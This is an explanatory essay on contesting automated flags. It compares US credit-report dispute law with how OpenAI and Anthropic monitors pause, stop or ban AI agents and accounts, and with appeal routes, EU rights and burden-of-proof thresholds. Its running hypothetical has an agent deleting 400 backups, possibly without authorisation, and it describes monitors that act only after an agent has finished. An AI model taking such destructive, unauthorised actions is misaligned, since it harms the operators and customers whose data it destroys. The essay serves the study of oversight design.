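Federal appeals courts have ruled that a comparison of this kind may not be enough. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), somebody had obtained credit cards in the name of Jennifer Cushman, a college student, and run up unpaid bills. Cushman told TransUnion she had never applied for the cards. A TransUnion clerk asked two of the card companies whether the identifying details in their records matched those in her credit report. They matched, as they would if an impostor had used her details, and TransUnion kept the accounts in her file. The company expected its clerks to complete ten investigations an hour.

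The court held that a bureau must do more than repeat what its sources tell it. How much more depends on whether the bureau has reason to doubt the source's reliability, and on how the cost of checking compares with the harm an error could do. Cushman had said the cards were fraudulent, so a jury could find that asking the card companies to match her details was not enough.

*Johnson v. MBNA* (2004) dealt with the furnisher's side. Edward Slater opened a credit card account before he married Linda Johnson. When Slater filed for bankruptcy, the bank MBNA told Johnson she owed the balance of about $17,000. Johnson replied that she had been only an authorised user, who may use the card but doesn't owe the debt. MBNA's staff checked the dispute against a computer summary that listed her as responsible, and confirmed the entry without looking for the original application.

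A jury awarded Johnson $90,300, and the appeals court upheld the award. MBNA had argued that the Act required only a brief look at its records, but the court held that a furnisher's investigation must be reasonable. MBNA also said it no longer had the application. The court answered that MBNA could then at least have told the bureaus it could not conclusively verify the debt.

*Hinkle v. Midland* (2016) extended this reasoning to debt buyers, which buy unpaid accounts and may receive little more than a data file. Teri Hinkle disputed debts that Midland had bought. Midland matched her details to its own data and reported the debts as verified. The court held that a furnisher must have evidence that a disputed debt is genuine before reporting it as verified, and must otherwise report that it could not verify the debt. A jury could therefore find Midland's check unreasonable.

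The choice of word matters because a bureau must change or delete an entry it cannot verify. A debt buyer that admits it has no documents may lose the entry, so it has a good reason to call a match a verification. Many disputes raise this problem. The CFPB's 2012 report linked almost 40% of the disputes that bureaus handled to debts in collection.

### What happens to the borrower's evidence

Bureaus and furnishers have had time to adapt to these rulings, but the CFPB found much the same conduct at Equifax. It said Equifax accepted the furnisher's answer without review in the vast majority of disputes, even when the borrower's documents contradicted it. It also said Equifax staff violated company policy by not reading most of the documents that people sent through its website.

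Equifax also had strict rules on which documents it accepted. It generally required a name, an address and a full account number, and for some documents the furnisher's letterhead, though many reliable documents show only part of an account number. Equifax did not publish its criteria or tell people why it had rejected a document, so a borrower could lose a dispute because of a partial account number and never learn the reason.

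The CFPB alleges that Experian accepted answers from furnishers that could not be true, such as an overdue amount larger than the whole debt, or a first missed payment dated a month after the borrower had paid the balance down to zero. It also alleges that Experian sometimes used fixed rules to make such data look consistent, without asking the furnisher what had happened. This is worse than leaving the contradiction in place, because the contradiction might have led somebody to the error.

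The complaint alleges that Experian did not properly investigate some disputes. Experian allegedly forwarded more than 2 million disputes late between January 2018 and October 2021. Over another period of about a year, it allegedly deleted more than 100,000 disputed accounts instead of completing the investigations on time, then later put some of the information back. It is also accused of refusing to investigate most disputes about "hard inquiries", the entries that show a lender checked someone's file after a credit application.

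The CFPB found that some Equifax letters announcing dispute results said both that the company had verified an item and that it had deleted it. About 250,000 people received letters saying that an investigation was still going on when it had ended.

Borrowers often dispute an uncorrected error again, and Equifax handled these repeat disputes badly too. If someone disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days, the company presumed the later disputes were frivolous unless they contained new information. But someone who had already sent conclusive evidence would have nothing new to add, and Equifax had no good way to tell whether the person was repeating a groundless claim or its own first investigation had failed.

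Equifax also could not easily look up earlier disputes, because it kept the information in several systems. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) suggests that this may be a wider problem. About 90% of the people in the complaints it examined said that they had already disputed the issue with the bureau. In 2024 and the first half of 2025, Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian confirmed it at close to the rate consumers reported. Differences in record-keeping probably explain part of the gap. Some people may have claimed disputes that never took place, but it seems unlikely that Equifax's and TransUnion's customers did this so much more often than Experian's.

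Equifax also did too little to keep deleted entries from returning. It usually kept a hidden record of a deleted entry so that its system could block the same data, but it sometimes erased the entry completely, which left nothing to compare with new data. Even with a hidden record, the block worked only if certain details matched almost exactly, so a debt could return under the name of a new debt collector. When people complained that a deleted entry had come back, Equifax treated the complaint as a first dispute.

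### "Legal" and "factual" disputes

Bureaus and furnishers also argue that they don't have to investigate "legal" disputes, which concern what the borrower owes under a contract or statute, but only "factual" ones, which concern events, such as whether a payment arrived. They say a bureau is not a court and cannot rule on whether a contract is valid, so a borrower who wants such a ruling should sue the lender. In *DeAndrade v. Trans Union* (2008), a federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument from a bureau after a borrower challenged the validity of a mortgage.

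The main objection to letting furnishers refuse legal disputes is that the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the accuracy of "any item of information" and has no exception for legal questions. Legal and factual disputes are also hard to separate, since whether someone owes a debt usually depends on both facts and law. Johnson's liability to MBNA was a legal question, but the card application could have answered it. If furnishers could refuse every legal dispute, they could refuse many of the disputes that are easiest to settle.

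Several appeals courts have since moved to a more practical test, based on whether an investigator could objectively and readily verify the error. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, applied this test to bureaus in *Sessa v. Trans Union* (2023). The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, applied it to furnishers in *Holden v. Holiday Inn Club Vacations* (2024). The buyers in *Holden* said they had validly cancelled their timeshare contracts and owed nothing more, but they lost because the effect of the contracts was in doubt. In March 2025 the Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Johnson*, adopted a similar test for furnishers in *Roberts v. Carter-Young*.

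The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has demanded more of furnishers. In *Gross v. CitiMortgage* (2022), it held that a lender's investigation could be unreasonable if the lender failed to work out that a state law had abolished the debt. Courts there also treat a literally true entry as inaccurate if its presentation is misleading. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, repeats this rule in the Experian case.

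The practical test seems better than the old labels because it depends on what evidence exists and how clear it is. It would also work for disputes about agents, since a reviewer can readily check an agent's actions against a ticket that specifies which backups to delete, but not against a vague request for more space. However, people whose contracts or instructions are unclear get no remedy under this kind of test, and the entry stays on file while they look for one elsewhere.

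### Mass disputes and the cost of reading them

The credit reporting industry's strongest complaint is about the volume of disputes. Credit repair firms can send template letters challenging every unfavourable entry, accurate or not, hoping that a furnisher will fail to answer in time. Kuehn and colleagues report that the industry opposed a 2024 proposal to help people whom an abuser had forced into debt, partly because it expected credit repair operators to misuse the new protection.

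The CFPB's own figures support the concern about volume. The agency received about 3.9 million complaints about the three national bureaus in the 18 months to June 2025, and complaints about them had risen by almost 3,000% since January 2020. The CFPB attributes the growth partly to credit repair firms and to people who give credit advice on social media. It also notes that more people are complaining, they file more complaints at a time, and many file again later. It adds that language models and AI agents are increasing the demands on companies and government. An operator could likewise use an agent to dispute every flag the operator receives.

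The Act lets a bureau end an investigation if it reasonably decides that a dispute is frivolous, for example because the borrower hasn't supplied enough information. The bureau then has five business days to tell the borrower its reasons and what information it needs. Regulation V lets a furnisher reject a dispute that substantially repeats an earlier one, unless the borrower adds relevant new information.

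A filter for frivolous disputes makes errors, as a monitor does. Suppose a bureau receives 100,000 disputes, of which 20,000 concern real errors. A filter that rejects 90% of the groundless disputes and 5% of the genuine ones would remove 73,000 and leave 27,000 to investigate. That would save nearly three-quarters of the work but turn away 1,000 people whose reports are wrong. Those people depend on the notice that explains what was missing from their disputes, so the notice matters as much as the filter's accuracy.

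Reading disputes carefully would be expensive but probably affordable. If a person spent ten minutes on each of Equifax's 765,000 monthly disputes, the work would take 127,500 hours a month and require about 850 full-time staff. At an assumed $70,000 each, they would cost roughly $60 million a year. According to the CFPB, the three national bureaus together already had US revenues of about $4 billion in 2011. Furnishers would have costs too, and complicated disputes would take more than ten minutes. But a filter would remove many of the simplest ones, and the test in *Cushman* already allows a bureau to spend less where little is at stake.

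Weak investigations also lead some people to sue. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* reports that federal consumer protection cases reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of disputes over credit reporting. The total doesn't show how many of the claims were justified.

### Enforcement since 2025

The CFPB issued its order against Equifax and sued Experian in January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The order required Equifax to change its practices and pay a $15 million penalty (CFPB, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*). The agency then changed direction under the Trump administration.

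In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew almost all of its guidance on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, including a 2022 circular on what makes the investigation of a dispute reasonable. Kuehn and colleagues note that the list of withdrawals did not include a 2022 opinion on "facially false" data, which tells credit bureaus to screen out logically impossible entries, such as the contradictory answers that Experian allegedly accepted. The withdrawals did not change the Act, Regulation V or the court rulings, so the deadlines and the duty to investigate still apply, but credit bureaus and furnishers now have much less CFPB guidance on what those duties involve.

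The agency also dropped cases. In March 2025 it abandoned a suit against the leasing company Acima, which it had accused of failing to investigate direct disputes. In November the CFPB (2025) ended a 2023 order against TransUnion early and waived any breaches of it. The order concerned security freezes, which let people block access to their files. American Banker's *CFPB makes early exit from consent order against TransUnion* reports that the agency had by then gone ten months without a new enforcement action. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the agency announced in August 2026 that it would stop publishing people's written accounts of their complaints. This will make it harder for outsiders to find recurring failures.

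The Experian suit is one of the few that survived. In August 2025 Martinez reported for Reuters that a judge had dismissed it, but the dismissal was based on timing and left the CFPB free to try again. According to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the agency filed a new version of its complaint that month, the court refused to dismiss it in October, and Experian filed its answer in November. In mid-2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and the court had not decided whether the allegations were true.

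In an early ruling in the case, in May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held that the CFPB did not have to identify an actual error in somebody's Experian report, because the agency enforces the Act on the public's behalf. A borrower who sues does have to show an inaccuracy. Private lawsuits can therefore punish a bureau for a careless investigation that left a false entry in place, but they are a poor way to stop careless investigations in general. The CFPB's retreat leaves much of that work to the Federal Trade Commission and the states, which can also enforce the Act.

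## What can users and operators do today when their agent is flagged?

When a monitor stops an agent, the operator depends mainly on the AI company's own procedures. The Fair Credit Reporting Act's deadlines and duty to investigate don't help, because the Act covers reports about consumers. OpenAI's rules for its Astra models let some users restart a paused task, but they don't describe a way to get the company to rule that a flag was wrong. AI companies offer formal appeals mostly to people whose accounts they have restricted or closed.

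### How OpenAI pauses and stops Astra agents

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when the consequences could be serious, such as when it accesses or transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. Deleting 400 backups would count as a destructive change. The monitor examines the model's reasoning as well as its actions. It runs while the agent keeps working, so the agent may finish an action before the monitor flags it. In the backup case, some or all of the files might already be gone by the time the conversation stopped, and stopping it would not restore them.

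OpenAI says a flag means that the agent's actions need review, and does not establish that the user violated a policy or that the agent went against its instructions. But when the monitor blocks an API request, the operator's software receives an error with the code "misalignment_policy_violation". That code will probably appear in the operator's logs, and a colleague could easily mistake it for a confirmed violation.

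In ChatGPT and Codex, the monitor may pause a chat instead of ending it. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the user can then open "Review findings", read the explanation, and compare it with what they wanted and what the agent did. If they believe the agent acted safely and as instructed, they can let it continue where the product offers that option. OpenAI advises users who are unsure to leave the task stopped. The monitor stays on if the user continues, so it can pause the chat again. IT Brief New Zealand reports that users had a similar choice in an earlier OpenAI deployment with long-running sessions.

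Sometimes OpenAI can't provide a detailed explanation and the user can't resume the chat. OpenAI gives two examples, use on a mobile device and use under zero data retention, which means it doesn't keep a customer's data after handling the request. Companies often choose zero data retention because their work is sensitive, so some of the customers with the most reason to worry about a flag don't get a detailed explanation of it.

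In the API, whether OpenAI can block a flagged conversation depends on how the operator's software keeps track of it. If the software uses certain features of OpenAI's Responses API, such as reasoning that persists between requests, OpenAI can recognise a later request as part of the same conversation and block it. Without these features, the monitor can still raise an alert, but it doesn't stop the conversation automatically. The system doesn't cover the Chat Completions API, although other safety checks do. When Astra launched in September 2026, OpenAI said it had added misalignment monitoring to all external use of the model that involves tools. The current documentation describes narrower coverage, unless Astra agents can't use tools through Chat Completions.

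Nobody can resume an API conversation that the monitor has stopped. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that API requests come from a customer's software, so OpenAI has no screen of its own for showing the findings to a responsible person. OpenAI tells operators to stop sending actions, not to retry the blocked work automatically, and to have somebody review what the agent has already changed. After that review, the company with the backups could presumably start a new conversation. The new agent might not have a record of how many files the first one deleted, so somebody would need to find out before giving it the job.

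### What an alert leaves out

An operator can ask OpenAI to send alerts to its own server. The first message contains only an ID, which the operator's software uses to fetch the alert. The alert includes the request and response IDs, so the operator can find the affected work in its own records. It may also include a reason, which OpenAI describes as a category, not a transcript or a full investigation report. The reason can be blank, including for requests under zero data retention. The backup company might learn that the monitor flagged a possible destructive change, but not why the monitor classified it as something nobody had ordered.

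If the alert's "request_paused" field is true, OpenAI has registered a block. This doesn't mean that the agent has stopped, let alone that anyone has reversed its earlier actions, so an operator who relies on the field could leave a deletion running.

OpenAI also warns that alerts do not provide a complete audit history. Fetching an alert can fail because the record is missing or incomplete, or because the operator's key doesn't give access to it. A company therefore can't use its alerts alone to prove to a customer that no monitor flagged its agent last year. It needs to keep its own copies of the tool calls, the request numbers and the agent's instructions. If the company has zero data retention with OpenAI, those copies may be the only evidence left.

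The person affected may not receive the alert. In a ChatGPT workspace, only an owner can set up alerts, and personal accounts have no equivalent. Someone using another company's product built on the API depends on that company to tell them. OpenAI recommends showing the error to the user or operator responsible for the task, but the company could show only a generic error message.

### Five needs of someone contesting a flag

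To contest a flag, an operator needs notice of it, the reasons for it, access to the evidence, someone with the power to reverse the decision, and a corrected record afterwards. Credit reporting law is meant to meet all five needs, but often does so badly. OpenAI's arrangement meets some of them for some users.

| Need | Paused chat | Ended chat | Stopped API conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Message to the user | Message to the user | Error, plus an alert if the operator has set this up |
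| Reasons | Explanation under "Review findings" | No detailed explanation on mobile or under zero data retention | A category at most |
| Evidence | The chat and the agent's work | The agent's work | The operator's own records |
| Power to reverse | The user, where the product allows it | Nobody | Nobody |
| Corrected record | No procedure described | No procedure described | No procedure described |

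OpenAI meets the need for notice better than it meets users' other needs, but users of AI systems can't take notice for granted. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic promised to tell people when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns. Users can easily overlook a downgrade because they still get an answer. A stopped task is harder to miss, although an operator may not discover an overnight stop until the morning.

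Even users who can read the whole chat have incomplete evidence. OpenAI doesn't describe giving them the monitor's exact input, version or threshold. Without the input, the engineer can't tell whether the monitor misread the maintenance ticket or never received it. The engineer may also be unable to read the passage that caused the flag if it was in reasoning that the product doesn't display.

OpenAI's guidance includes no procedure for correcting the record. Its *Retrieve a safety alert* describes only how to fetch alerts. An operator can note in its own files that the ticket authorised the deletion, but it has no command for adding that note to OpenAI's copy. This would matter more if flags on agents affected how OpenAI assesses an account's risk, but the company hasn't said whether they do.

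### What it means when a user continues

When a user lets a paused chat continue, the user overrides the flag without OpenAI having decided that it was wrong. The user is not impartial, because they want the job finished and may have written the unclear instruction that caused the problem. Users can also approve dangerous actions out of habit, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts seem to have done.

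On the other hand, the user often has information that the monitor lacks. The engineer can check the maintenance ticket in a minute. Letting the engineer decide is reasonable if the only data at risk belongs to the engineer's company and the engineer has authority over it. It is less reasonable if the backups hold customers' files, because the customers would bear the loss without having a say in the decision.

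A developer could easily misuse these decisions as a measure of accuracy. Suppose a monitor pauses 100 chats and is wrong about 60 of them. Users continue after 50 of the wrong pauses and 20 of the right ones. If the developer counted every continuation as a false positive, it would report 70 false positives instead of 60. Those 70 would include 20 real problems and leave out 10 innocent chats that cautious users had abandoned. A monitor trained on them would learn to ignore some of the behaviour it is meant to catch.

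The user's decision to continue is still useful if the record describes it accurately, for example as "user continued; no independent review". That label would distinguish it from a reviewer's finding. A workspace owner who received the alert would also know that somebody had at least looked at the agent's work.

### Blocked requests and restricted accounts

OpenAI has separate automated checks for biology and cybersecurity requests, and these can withhold an answer. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a user who thinks a block was a mistake can press the thumbs-down button where there is one. A user whose clearly harmless or authorised requests are repeatedly blocked can write to Support with the message, the time, the request number and a short description of the task. OpenAI tells people to leave out proprietary data, but a confidential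 internal ticket may be the document that shows the work was authorised. A redacted copy might be enough if it still shows who ordered what.

OpenAI has a more formal procedure for accounts. People can appeal against warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, normally through a link in the email announcing the decision. Anyone who can't get to the email can use a form to appeal against a warning or closure. The appeal should explain the activity and why the decision was mistaken. OpenAI doesn't promise to restore a closed account, and its instructions include no deadline for a reply or figures on how many appeals succeed. A warning may be worth contesting even if it restricts nothing, because further violations can lead to closure.

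A person may already have reviewed the case by then. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which mainly concerns violence, says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations. They consider the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time, because automated systems can miss intent or nuance. OpenAI describes no such human check before the misalignment monitor stops an agent. The difference makes some sense, because a stop is much easier to recover from than a lost account, but OpenAI doesn't offer a staff review after the stop either. It says that it reviews appeals against enforcement decisions "to confirm the outcome", though an appeal should also be able to change the outcome.

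A user can appeal and learn nothing more about the decision, as one complaint on OpenAI's forum illustrates. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, the poster, tanwe, claims to work in cybersecurity recruiting and to have used ChatGPT to screen résumés containing terms such as "penetration testing" (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). OpenAI closed the account for "Cyber Abuse" and, according to the post, rejected the appeal with a standard message that ruled out further appeals.

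Nobody has publicly verified this account. The recruiter concluded that no person had reviewed the appeal because other users had quoted the same sentence, but a reviewer can read a case carefully and still send a form letter. A staff member moved the discussion to a private support ticket, so the outcome isn't public. If the account is accurate, the recruiter could have offered job postings, recruiting records and the original prompts as evidence, but couldn't tell from the reply whether any of them would have helped. Equifax created the same problem for borrowers when it rejected their documents without explaining why.

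Anthropic's procedure is similar. Banned users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. If Anthropic has put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, a member can click "Request a review". Users who disagree with a warning must send an email. Anthropic sets no deadline for its replies and has warned that they are taking longer than normal.

Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account. If the threshold is a fixed number, false positives alone could push a large operator over it. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an operator with 100,000 innocent sessions a month would get about 100 wrong flags, while one with 300 sessions would usually get none. Size shouldn't matter much if the threshold is a share of activity. Anthropic's guidance doesn't specify which it uses, and an operator would need to know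 before it could answer a warning properly.

### Anthropic's bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic regularly publishes counts of its bans and appeals. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million that the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives for the second half of 2025. No AI Lockout, a campaign against what it considers unfair account closures, quotes Anthropic's appeal figures for the second half of 2025. The oldest counts in the table come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

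| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In all three periods, there were three to four appeals for every 100 bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) recorded a slightly higher rate in the first half of 2025, with 35,000 appeals from 690,000 bans, or about five per 100.

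The share of appeals that succeeded changed much more. If it had stayed at 3.3% in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans instead of 42,000. Its systems may have made more mistakes as the number of bans grew, its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans, or the people appealing may have had stronger cases. Anthropic may also decide some appeals in a later period than the one in which it received them, which could distort the percentages.

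Like the counts of credit disputes, these figures can't show what share of all bans were wrong. An operator also can't use the 10.6% to estimate the chance of overturning a flag on an agent. Anthropic's totals combine bans for breaking its usage policy, breaking its terms of service and signing up from unsupported countries, and they don't show how many cases began with such a flag.

### What European law requires

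Three European Union laws give people rights against some automated decisions, but none was written with stopped agents in mind.

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, has the most detailed complaint procedure. Under Article 17, a company that stores information for its users must give reasons when it restricts their content or accounts because that information is illegal or breaks its terms. It must state the facts behind the decision, whether it used automation, and how the user can challenge the decision. Under Article 20, online platforms, which spread users' information to the public, must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision and may not resolve them by automated means alone. Under Article 21, the user can also go to a certified outside dispute body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. The smallest companies are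 generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

The Act probably doesn't apply when a typical agent is stopped. An agent deleting backups on a private server isn't publishing anything, so the rules for online platforms don't fit. The duty to give reasons also depends on the company's grounds for acting. OpenAI says a misalignment flag doesn't establish any violation by the user, so it may not have to explain the stop. The Act fits a closed account better, at least if it covers the service. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Act covers some aspects of Claude.ai but not others.

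Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a company makes entirely by automated means, if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Where the company relies on a contract or the person's explicit consent to make such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A maintenance job that fails for one night would rarely have a large enough effect to qualify, but the closure of an account on which a freelancer's income depends might. A company that operates an agent does not have this right itself, because the GDPR protects only individuals.

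Article 22 could apply even when a person formally makes the final decision. In December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that calculates scores for lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to deal with the person. By the same logic, the article might still apply to an AI company that has an employee close accounts, if the employee nearly always follows the monitor's score.

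Two other GDPR rights may be more useful to somebody whose agent has been stopped, because they apply however small the consequences, although neither would restart the agent. Article 15 gives people access to their personal data, which could include a flag stored under their name. Article 16 lets them correct inaccurate data and add their own statement to a record that is misleadingly incomplete. The engineer could ask OpenAI to record that a ticket had authorised the deletion. OpenAI might answer that its record is accurate because its monitor did raise a flag that night, so the engineer would have a stronger case for adding a statement than for correcting the record.

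Article 86 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems and rewording Article 22 of the GDPR.

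A monitor that only checks whether a coding agent is following instructions isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 86 wouldn't normally cover a stopped task. The list does include systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. If the engineer's employer used the monitor's flags to assess staff and dismissed the engineer over the deleted backups, the engineer would have a much better claim to an explanation. The explanation would have to come from the employer, who might have received only a category from OpenAI.

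## Who should have to prove that a flag is right or wrong?

Even after a full explanation of a flag, an operator may be unable to prove that the agent had permission, and the AI company may be unable to prove that it didn't. The burden of proof then decides the outcome. The term covers three separate rules: who must produce evidence, how strong that evidence must be, and who loses if the question stays unclear.

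Suppose the maintenance ticket in the backup case has disappeared. The AI company might have to produce the transcript, and the operator might have to produce any records left in its ticketing system. Another rule would set how likely it must be that the deletion was unauthorised before the company can restrict the operator. If neither side could establish whether it was authorised, someone would still have to decide whether the flag stays on the operator's record.

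American courts use several standards for the strength of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives rough probabilities for them, though courts don't officially use numbers. Most civil cases require a claim to be more likely than not (above 50%). "Clear and convincing" evidence might mean 75% to 80%, and proof beyond reasonable doubt 95%. O. J. Simpson was acquitted of murder and then lost a civil case over the same death, partly because the civil standard was lower.

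### Credit law's two answers

Under credit law, the burden of proof depends on the stage of the dispute. If nobody can verify an entry during a reinvestigation, it has to be removed, so the borrower wins when the facts stay unclear. In court, the borrower generally has to show that the entry was inaccurate.

The difference mattered in *Suluki v. Credit One Bank, NA* (Chin, 2025), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers New York. Khalilah Suluki found a Credit One card on her credit reports and said her mother had opened it without permission. Her mother told the bank that they had opened it together to build Suluki's credit. The bank's investigators confirmed the entry after finding that Suluki's personal details matched the account and that somebody had made regular payments, which came from a bank account the two women shared.

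The CFPB and FTC supported Suluki in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and Federal Trade Commission* (2023). Relying on *Hinkle*, they argued that a furnisher with inconclusive evidence must delete the entry. Otherwise, they said, victims of identity theft would have to prove that they did not open an account, even though the furnisher is better placed to find out who did.

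The court accepted that the evidence left a real dispute about whether Suluki had given permission. She still lost, because she couldn't show that a reasonable investigation would have led the bank to a different conclusion. Her affidavit lacked the police report the bank had asked for, and it gave her own Social Security number as the suspect's. The police had told her they couldn't take a report without paperwork from the bank. The court held that the bank had enough evidence to verify this entry, and it didn't reject the rule about deleting unverifiable ones.

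That is hard to reconcile with the court's view that the truth was still in dispute. The mother knew her daughter's details and could use the shared account, so most of the bank's evidence would have looked the same whether or not the daughter had given permission. The regular payments are some evidence against identity theft, since the bank's investigator said they are highly unusual in such cases, but they might be less unusual when the suspect is a parent.

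In July 2026 another federal appeals court went further in *Ward v. National Credit Systems, Inc* (Tymkovich, 2026). Robbin Ward's daughter had used copies of his driving licence and Social Security card to rent a flat in his name, and had left rent unpaid. Ward told the debt collector that he was a victim of identity theft, but the collector confirmed the debt. A jury awarded Ward $500,000 for emotional distress. The appeals court overturned the verdict, holding that a borrower must prove an inaccuracy that the furnisher could have "objectively and readily" verified. Even a confession from the daughter wouldn't have been enough, because the collector would have had to judge whether she was telling the truth.

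Ward also relied on the duty to remove debts that can't be verified. Judge Tymkovich answered that this duty applies when a furnisher decides that further investigation would be futile, and that the collector had instead decided the debt was accurate. The ruling gives furnishers another reason to call a doubtful debt verified, because the borrower must then prove the error in court.

Borrowers can struggle to do that even with expert help. The Fourth Circuit (2025) uses a similar test but requires a borrower only to allege facts that would meet it. A federal court in South Carolina, which must follow the Fourth Circuit, still dismissed a claim by a man who said a car dealer had forged his signature. He had sent a handwriting expert's report with his dispute, according to Orrick's *Court dismisses FCRA claims, finds signature dispute not ‘readily verifiable’* (2026).

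These rulings are a poor model for disputes about flags. They decide when a furnisher must pay for a bad investigation, and it is reasonable to make people prove their case before they collect damages. Correcting a record costs much less than paying damages, so an AI company could withdraw a doubtful flag without admitting that it owes the operator anything.

### How likely must misbehaviour be before a company acts?

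The strength of evidence a company needs should depend on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that the agent misbehaved, C the cost of acting against an innocent agent, and H the cost of holding back when the agent did misbehave. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)C, and the expected cost of holding back is pH. Acting is therefore cheaper when

pH > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

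Suppose that a pause does 1 unit of harm to an innocent operator and that failing to stop real misbehaviour does 200. The company should pause the agent if the probability of misbehaviour is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. If closing the account does 100 units of harm to an innocent operator, the company should close it only if the probability is above 100/300, or about 33%.

In the earlier example, a session with one flag had an 8% chance of being bad. Pausing it has an expected loss of 0.92 units, compared with 16 for doing nothing and 92 for closing the account. So the flag justifies a pause but not a closure.

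In *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, Jellema (2025) traces this formula to 1960s work on criminal trials. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the formula gives a threshold of 91%. Critics object that it leaves out the value of correct verdicts. Jellema cites a review in which reasonable assumptions about that value produced thresholds from 55% to 95%.

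The same objection applies to monitors, because even a correct pause takes a reviewer's time. If every review adds a loss of 1 unit, the threshold for a pause doubles to (1 + 1)/201, or about 1%, which is still well below 8%.

A more important assumption behind the 33% threshold is that the company must either close the account or do nothing, when it could also pause the agent. If a pause would prevent 180 of the 200 units of harm, closure would prevent only another 20, while doing an extra 99 units of harm to an innocent operator. The threshold for going from a pause to a closure would then be 99/119, or 83%.

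A longer pause also does more harm to an innocent operator. If each hour does 1 unit of harm, an 8% suspicion justifies a pause of about 17 hours. A company that leaves agents paused for a week needs much stronger evidence than one that reviews them overnight.

The result also depends on whose harm the company counts. The AI company chooses the threshold, but a wrong closure mostly harms the operator. If the company counted only a tenth of that harm, its threshold would fall from 33% to 10/210, or about 5%, and an 8% suspicion would seem to justify closing the account.

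At any threshold below 50%, the company will sometimes act against operators who are probably innocent. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) argues that a judge should never find someone guilty when innocence is more likely. He says a false conviction is always worse than a false acquittal because both fail to do justice, but a false conviction also punishes someone who doesn't deserve it. This argument is about findings of guilt, so it still allows precautions. A company might reasonably close an account when the probability of guilt is 40% to protect other people, but it shouldn't record that the operator broke a rule.

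### Why the AI company should carry the burden

The AI company usually holds the best evidence of what happened. It knows which monitor raised the flag, what that monitor received and what its threshold was. In the backup case, the company's transcript may even include the ticket, because the agent read it during the session. A reviewer with the full transcript could find the ticket in minutes, even if the monitor never received it.

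The company can also collect some evidence before a dispute begins. Anthropic now gives its monitor the current state of a code repository before any command that could discard unsaved work. This takes very few resources and lets the monitor check what the command might discard. An operator who had to reconstruct that state a week later might find that the repository had changed.

The company's threshold also determines how many innocent operators it flags. If operators had to prove their innocence each time, the company could lower the threshold and leave them to do the extra work. Making the company prove its flags, or pay for wrong ones, would give it a reason to count the operators' costs. The company can also spread those costs across all operators. If one operator in 1,000 loses $5,000 to a wrong flag each year, the company could cover the losses by charging every operator $5 a year.

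American courts don't automatically put the burden on whoever has more information, though. Advocate's *The case of the missing evidence* warns California lawyers not to assume that courts will. A court that shifts the burden is judging that the defendant probably did something wrong that made it practically impossible for the other side to prove its case. In a case described in Wisconsin Law Journal's *Admiralty* (2015), a federal appeals court refused to shift the burden to a party that had no knowledge of the facts in question. An AI company could make the same argument about authorisation, since it often can't know what an engineer's manager approved in a meeting.

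### Why the operator should carry it

Only the operator may know what somebody authorised, and it can produce a single document to show that someone gave permission. A company asked to prove that nobody did would need to rule out every ticket, email and conversation in another firm.

Operators can often do this in advance. By default, Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code trusts only the code repository the user is working in, but users can list other servers and services that belong to them. Taking five minutes to do this may prevent many disputes, while vague instructions create doubt that the AI company can't easily resolve.

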